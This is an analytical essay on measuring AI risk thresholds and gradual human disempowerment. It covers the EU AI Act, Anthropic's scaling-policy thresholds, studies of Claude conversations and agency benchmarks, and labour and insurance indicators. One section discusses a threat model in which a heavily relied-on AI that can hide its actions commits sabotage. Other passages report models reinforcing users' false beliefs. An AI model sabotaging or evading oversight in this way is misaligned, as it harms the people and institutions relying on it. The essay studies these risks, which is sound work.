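The EU AI Act has a similar criterion, though in a less prominent place. The Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this figure, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters, training data and benchmark results, but two concern its use. One is the number of registered end users. The other is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

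Ten thousand is a low threshold in an economy with more than 30 million businesses. Reaching it doesn't automatically mean a model is classified as posing systemic risk, because the presumption concerns only the impact on the market, and the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria. But the Act at least allows a model's reach to count toward that classification.

The criterion is a crude measure of dependence. Ten thousand companies that use a model to polish their emails count the same as ten thousand that use it to decide who gets a loan. The Commission also applies the criterion to each model separately, so ten models with 9,000 business users each would fall below the threshold even if together they had 90,000. Once the Commission designates a model, the provider's main duties are to evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties are better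 suited to a dangerous model than to an economy that relies too heavily on AI.

### Reliance in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one of them depends partly on usage. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. A system crosses the threshold when these conditions together make it plausible that it could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

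A model could therefore cross this threshold without becoming any more capable, for example if a government started using it to run sensitive systems. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use heavily in their own work, and perhaps later to models in government and other high-stakes settings.

Anthropic sets no number for "high" reliance comparable to the 45 million users or the 130 points, so the decision is a matter of judgement. The company's ratings of misalignment risk have so far changed for other reasons. In July 2026 it rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model showed no new worrying tendencies, and it attributed the later rise to "low" to the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not mention how much people depend on the models in either explanation.

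At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage. An obedient AI system that did nearly all of a ministry's work would meet this standard, although the officials might no longer be able to do it themselves. Reliance matters to Anthropic here because it gives a misaligned model more opportunity to do damage, whereas in gradual disempowerment the reliance itself is the problem.

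### A threshold on the speed of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to an aggregate threshold, because a trend across many models can also meet it. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubled rate of AI progress.

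Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The new rate must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration if it continues. Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double progress.

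The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI helped much and now gain 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the company had once sustained 13 points a year without AI, the acceleration over that best earlier period is only about 1.5 times.

#### The decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic applied both routes to Claude Opus 5.5 in the model's *System Card* (22 September 2026). On the first, it judged the model far from able to substitute for its researchers. On the second, it reported that it had not measured a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing was consistent with this.

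That phrase combines the speed with its cause. Anthropic could report this either if progress had sped up by less than a factor of two or if it had doubled for reasons other than AI. The speed-up was probably too small, since Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the card's estimate at a factor of at least 1.5. Anthropic was also describing what it had measured, whereas its policy counts a doubling even if Anthropic only expects it.

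The external testing supports the decision less than "consistent" might suggest. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

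#### Judging the cause

Anthropic had given its view of the cause a month earlier, in its August risk report, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. This makes attribution difficult, because the cause of a trend can change while its rate stays the same. For example, a new training method might start an acceleration that would have faded within months if AI had not taken over more of the work.

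METR reviewed the same evidence with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

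For its broader assessment, METR judged the cause largely by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is running at twice the old rate and the causes add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. This would satisfy the attribution condition, because Anthropic's policy does not require AI to produce the whole doubling.

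METR called the figure very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two problems with the measured acceleration: the benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The Indian Express reported that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and an individual's gains do not carry over to the whole company.

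#### From "not crossed" to "met" in seven weeks

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. The main statements, several of which Zinner quotes from Anthropic's filings, came in quick succession:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic does not find a sustained doubling due to AI when it releases Opus 5.5 |
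| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

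The last two statements are compatible because the first is about one model, while Anthropic based the second on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The Romanian outlet Playtech also reports the change between the two filings in *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, and stresses that the change does not mean Anthropic's AI can already improve itself autonomously.

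A few days earlier, Cotra (2026) had read the evidence differently in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

Counting expected progress is a sensible answer to late data, since Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR was not allowed to publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details would show other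 developers how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

The episode shows that a developer can operate a threshold that depends on a trend and a judgement about its cause. Such a threshold also leaves the developer much discretion. Anthropic wrote the definition, revised it twice in 2026, holds most of the data and decides when the threshold has been met.

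Anthropic also decides most of the consequences. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and tests of its models' alignment. Its strongest commitment is to delay development until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but this applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match them and to delay development if necessary. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

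### What AI lacks

The older fields look like good models for AI because they seem to have an agreed quantity, long data series and a body with the power to act. In fact only some of them have all three:

| Field | Agreed quantity? | Long data series? | Body with power to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Yes, once the market is defined | Yes | Yes, agencies and courts |
| Large banks | Yes, by convention | Yes, from bank accounts | Yes, national supervisors |
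| Climate | Yes | Yes | Not worldwide; yes within the EU |
| Online platforms | For users, not for harm | No | Yes, the European Commission |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Partly | A few years, mostly private | Only the company itself |
| Human influence over institutions | No | Very little | None with this task |

The two incomplete precedents are the most useful for AI. The EU could regulate platforms without a measure of harm because it had authority and a simple way to choose whom to question. Climate negotiators had an excellent measure but lacked authority. If AI policy could start with only a measure or only authority, authority would probably be worth more.

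The lack of an agreed quantity may be temporary. Economists devised the HHI around 1950, but American agencies did not put it into their merger guidelines until 1982. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, seventeen years before scientists could express the problem as a carbon budget. Anthropic's difficulty defining a doubling is therefore not unusual for a quantity this new. A single number for human influence may never exist, because people disagree about whose influence should count. But the Basel Committee had a similar problem with "systemic importance" and settled for a weighted list of indicators.

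Financial supervisors have also begun to measure a kind of reliance directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they identify technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. They consider how many firms use a supplier for critical functions and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government could in principle keep a similar register for AI systems in hospitals, courts or welfare offices. It would show where officials could no longer manage without a particular supplier, but not whether anyone had lost influence as a result.

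Authority is harder to obtain. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the overall risk depends on many developers. It argued that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it recommended that third parties oversee all the leading developers. A national government could give a regulator that authority over companies in its territory, as the EU has partly done. Between countries, the climate record suggests that the gap in authority could last for decades, and it could last longer for AI if governments see delegation as a source of military or economic strength.

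The missing data series is the easiest gap to close and the only one that could become permanent if nobody acts soon. Climate scientists can reconstruct the atmosphere of past centuries from air bubbles trapped in ice, but later researchers will have no similar way to reconstruct how often officials overruled a computer's recommendation in 2026, or how long a ministry would have needed to go back to doing the work by hand. Unless someone records these things while people still make most of the decisions, there will be no baseline for measuring the change.

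## Attempts to measure human disempowerment

Researchers have started to collect some of the missing evidence. They have searched AI conversations for signs that users are giving up their own judgement, tested whether models encourage people to keep it, and looked for AI's effects in payroll records. Much of this work concerns individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is mainly about people's influence over institutions.

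### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues proposed a list of indicators in 2025. Some of them already have data:

| Indicator | Are there data today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes, for decades | It also changes for reasons unrelated to AI |
| AI's share of GDP | No official series | Nobody has agreed what to count |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No | Companies rarely record or publish this |
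| Spending by AI systems without supervision | No | Payment records don't show who made the choice |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Partly | Detection software makes mistakes |
| Relationships between people and AI | Partly, from surveys | Depth is harder to measure than frequency |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, from the text of laws | Laws were complex before AI |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Partly, from government registers | Registers often leave out security agencies |
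| Effectiveness of democratic processes | Partly | Researchers disagree about how much influence voters have now |

Some of the best data is on labour's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, but the figure depends on the definition. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose measure covers businesses outside farming, put it at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. Much of the decline came before companies had useful language models, so AI cannot have caused most of it.

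AI's share of GDP is harder to define. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to separate it from both labour and capital. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract and pays its lawyers $600 of that. It then switches to AI, paying $50 per contract for the system and $100 for a lawyer to check the result. AI's share is 5% if statisticians count what the firm pays for AI, but 50% if they count the wages that AI replaced. The first figure could stay small even if AI did nearly all the work, because competition might keep AI cheap.

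Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state suggests another indicator that is not on their list, the share of government revenue that depends on people's work. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue. Some of that was tax on investment income, but the Treasury could separate most of it out. A steady fall in the share from wages would be fairly direct evidence that the government was becoming less dependent on workers.

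Political scientists have also tried to measure citizens' influence directly. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public opinion on 1,779 American policy questions with what the government later did. After accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens seemed to have almost no independent influence. Other researchers replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that the middle class got its way nearly half the time when the two disagreed.

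Researchers could repeat this kind of study as governments adopt AI, but they would start from a disputed baseline. The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a related problem with Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that society responds to people well enough to correct its mistakes. If they have overestimated how well it responds, the rest of their argument needs re-examining.

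### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes a more general measure. It uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if losing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux want to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

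For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Officials | AI systems | Coalitions of officials only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
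| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI systems on the committee, officials still have 60% of the seats, but only one of the ten coalitions can decide without an AI system's vote. Officials therefore lose the power to decide alone faster than they lose seats. Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

The measure is precise once somebody has written down the decision rule. But real organisations rarely work by formal votes, and an AI system can have influence without one. Suppose the committee hires staff from a shortlist drawn up by an AI system. The table would show five officials in full control, although they never saw most of the applicants. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as one of three ways people lose agency, alongside removing people from decisions and giving AI systems decision-making power.

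They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, because a measurement of influence describes only one moment. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence. A single value on this scale does not show whether a loss of influence is permanent or how influence is distributed among people.

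Development economists have dealt with the distribution problem by surveying individuals. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) describes an index of women's empowerment in agriculture, which gives each person a disempowerment score and counts her as disempowered if that score exceeds a fixed cut-off. If 40 out of 100 women are above the cut-off, and those 40 lack adequate control in half of the surveyed areas on average, the overall disempowerment score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

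A similar survey about AI could ask benefit claimants or employees to say who made the last important decision about them and whether they could have changed it. Statisticians could repeat the survey every year to show which groups were losing influence. One weakness is that people often don't know whether AI made a decision about them.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a composite measure of how power is shifting among the groups that develop, use or live with AI. The index could help detect a few companies gaining power while everyone else loses it. It would be less useful if those companies' managers were handing decisions to AI.

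### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues studied what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agencies are following him, or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word and later regrets. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values,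 the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Serious cases were rare:

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
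| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

A rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million. The risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

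The classifier's accuracy matters a great deal at such low rates. On a validation set, over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. Several of the main results depend on the line between those two levels. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%, as high as the measured rate of distorted beliefs. The study could also have missed many cases, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

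They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow people over time. In a million conversations, 760 severe cases could involve 760 people or a much smaller group who return every day. These possibilities would call for quite different responses.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain it. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Fewer people may also have rated conversations to complain about basic failures as the models improved, which would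 have made other conversations a larger share of the sample.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were much lower where users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. A developer that relied on customer satisfaction could therefore miss much of the problem, or make it worse by training models to win approval.

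This is good evidence that some people hand over their judgement to AI, but it is only indirect evidence of gradual disempowerment. A citizen could hold accurate beliefs and act on her own values while a government that no longer needed her taxes ignored her. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two may be linked, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the people in those teams had given up much of their judgement. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

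Anthropic also controls the data. Other developers can use the study's published prompts to classify their own conversations, but outsiders cannot check the original result. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the analysis of trends had to rely on rated ones. A regulator that wanted to compare companies over time would have to get several of them to run the same classifier regularly and let an auditor check samples with users' permission.

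### Testing whether models support agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) avoided the privacy problem by using simulated users. They tested 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency. GPT-4.1 wrote and screened the questions, leaving 500 for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 then graded each answer out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

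| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |

In one test, a statistics student asked for guidance on a regression problem rather than a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, which earned all ten points, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and got zero.

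Some of the scoring choices are debatable. Sturgeon and colleagues tested for value manipulation by inventing users with very unusual priorities, such as a strong preference for palindromes. They penalised models that steered these users towards ordinary benefits like money, which a friend might reasonably do. Anthropic's models supported human agency the most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%.

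Sturgeon and colleagues checked the AI grader by having 468 people assess 900 answers. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.583, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. The grader predicted the average opinion fairly well, but people disagreed widely about what supports agency.

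Several recent models were much more likely than older ones to ask clarifying questions. But scores for maintaining social boundaries, which includes declining to act as a user's romantic partner, fell from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. Capability thresholds are usually based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. Support for agency seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on its capability, so scores can rise or fall with each release.

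A model that supports individual agency will not necessarily reduce the risk to society. Suppose a new model causes half as much loss of judgement per conversation as the old one, but people trust it more and use it three times as often. The total loss rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). An employer could also still replace its accountants with a model that asks excellent clarifying questions.

Such models could still be useful because people who keep their skills and hold accurate beliefs are probably better able to supervise AI systems and notice when a government stops listening to them. But the benchmark cannot measure how large this effect is. Its tests are in English and last only one exchange, and Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool that developers should not use as a target. Moon and Boudreaux call for a different agency evaluation that would test whether AI reduces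 the number of people who can determine an outcome.

### Jobs, adoption and forecasts

Labour statistics come closer to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people's economic influence depends partly on employers needing them. In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to report a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement, but employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers.

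Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused. The 2025 analysis compared jobs within the same firm, so a fall in one company's sales could not easily explain the result. But technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates may have reduced demand for young programmers in particular. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in the exposed occupations they studied. This does not rule out an effect on young Americans, especially after the models improved.

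Even a proven effect would be an ambiguous sign of disempowerment. Young people who cannot find work lose income and bargaining power, but those who move into equally well-paid jobs may lose neither. Older workers may meanwhile have kept or increased their influence.

On one US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such adoption figures do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones, a weakness they share with the EU AI Act's count of business users. The post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, and asking whether people can still predict what a system will do.

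Asking companies directly produces answers that are hard to interpret. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. In the early months no company said yes, which could mean that AI was not responsible or that companies did not want to admit it.

Forecasters try to deal with the delay in official data. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss Metaculus forecasts that include a possible fall in total American employment by 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, has projected growth of about 3% between 2024 and 2034. These forecasts differ enough that future employment data could help test the disempowerment theory.

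Forecasts about political influence are much weaker. A market on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030 at 34%, but with very little trading. The question came from a Forecasting Research Institute study that asked AI experts which questions would be most informative about catastrophic risk, which suggests that at least some experts see administrative disempowerment as a useful warning sign. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public website, collects indicators for the economy, culture and society, but it can't make anyone act on them.

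### An illustration: decisions about medical treatment

One plausible indicator of lost human influence is the share of a sector's consequential decisions that AI makes without human review. The following example applies this indicator to health insurance, using invented numbers and rules.

| Part of the indicator | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an insurer pays for treatment that costs more than $1,000 |
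| Human review | A qualified person reads the patient's file and can change the result |
| Data source | Insurers' decision logs and test cases that auditors plant |
| Baseline | Results for the same types of decision in 2026 |
| Trigger | The adjusted share for the whole sector exceeds 40% |
| Responsible body | The insurance regulator, under a trigger that parliament sets in advance |
| Consequence | Insurers stop automating more decisions until their staff show that they can handle a month's requests without AI |

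The planted cases are there to detect rubber-stamping. *A few quick thoughts* proposes sending human overseers examples that they should flag and checking whether they do. The adjusted share (U) could combine these results with the logs:

U = a + (1 − a) × (1 − d/d₀)

Here a is the share of decisions with no reviewer, d is the share of planted errors that reviewers now catch, and d₀ is the share they caught in the baseline year. Suppose 30% of decisions have no reviewer, and reviewers catch 60% of planted errors, down from 90% in 2026. Then

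U = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.53

The logs alone would give 30%, which is below the trigger, while the adjusted figure of 53% is above it. The adjustment is crude, because a reviewer who misses an error may still have read the file. But it prevents a signature from counting as full review when reviewers have stopped noticing mistakes.

This concern is realistic. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. An insurer's logs could list all such decisions as reviewed by a doctor.

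Insurers could get around the indicator in other ways. They could split a $1,500 treatment into two $750 decisions, or let an AI system choose which files the reviewers see. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases. A reader commented on the forum post that staff who spot an error may still not act, because they fear legal liability, or may act too late. Planted cases would reveal this only if auditors checked what happened after a reviewer raised the alarm.

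The regulator could also misread the indicator when insurers report honestly. Suppose insurers let AI approve simple requests immediately but keep doctors in charge of every refusal. The indicator would rise even though patients were getting treatment sooner and none were worse off. Publishing refusals separately would help. The regulator could make the opposite mistake if doctors read only an AI-written summary of each file, because they might catch most planted errors while depending heavily on the system they are supposed to check.

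The trigger could still come too late. An insurer that plans to automate may stop training new reviewers long before it removes people from decisions. By the time the share passed 40%, the experienced staff might have left, leaving nobody able to pass the one-month test. The regulator would get an earlier warning by tracking the number of trained reviewers, or by testing whether new models can do their work.

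The trigger applies to the whole sector, so the regulator would still have to decide what each insurer must do. It might exempt insurers whose own share is low. A small insurer could automate everything without changing the sector total much, so the regulator would probably need a second limit for individual companies.

### Which obstacles more data would remove

Several of these obstacles come mainly from missing data. Companies could log which decisions a person reviewed, and auditors could plant test cases. Developers could apply the same classifier to their conversations, and researchers could follow volunteers for several years to see whether heavy users lose confidence in their own judgement. A regulator with legal access could start collecting most of this data before there is a complete theory of disempowerment.

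Other obstacles need better theory. The forum post *I started with a workplace question* asks when individual dependence on AI adds up to a loss of institutional influence. Conversation data alone cannot answer this, because researchers must first specify how dependence leads to lost influence. They must also explain how influence lost in one sector affects the next, and where the loss becomes hard to reverse. Without that theory, parliament has no scientific reason to set the insurance trigger at 40% instead of 30%, though it could still choose a cautious number.

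Some disagreements would remain even with perfect data and a good theory, because people care about different forms of influence. Suppose everyone knew that automated insurance decisions were faster and equally accurate, but that doctors and patients could no longer change them. One patient might gladly accept this, while another might insist on being able to argue with a person. Both could agree that the 53% figure is correct and still want different limits.
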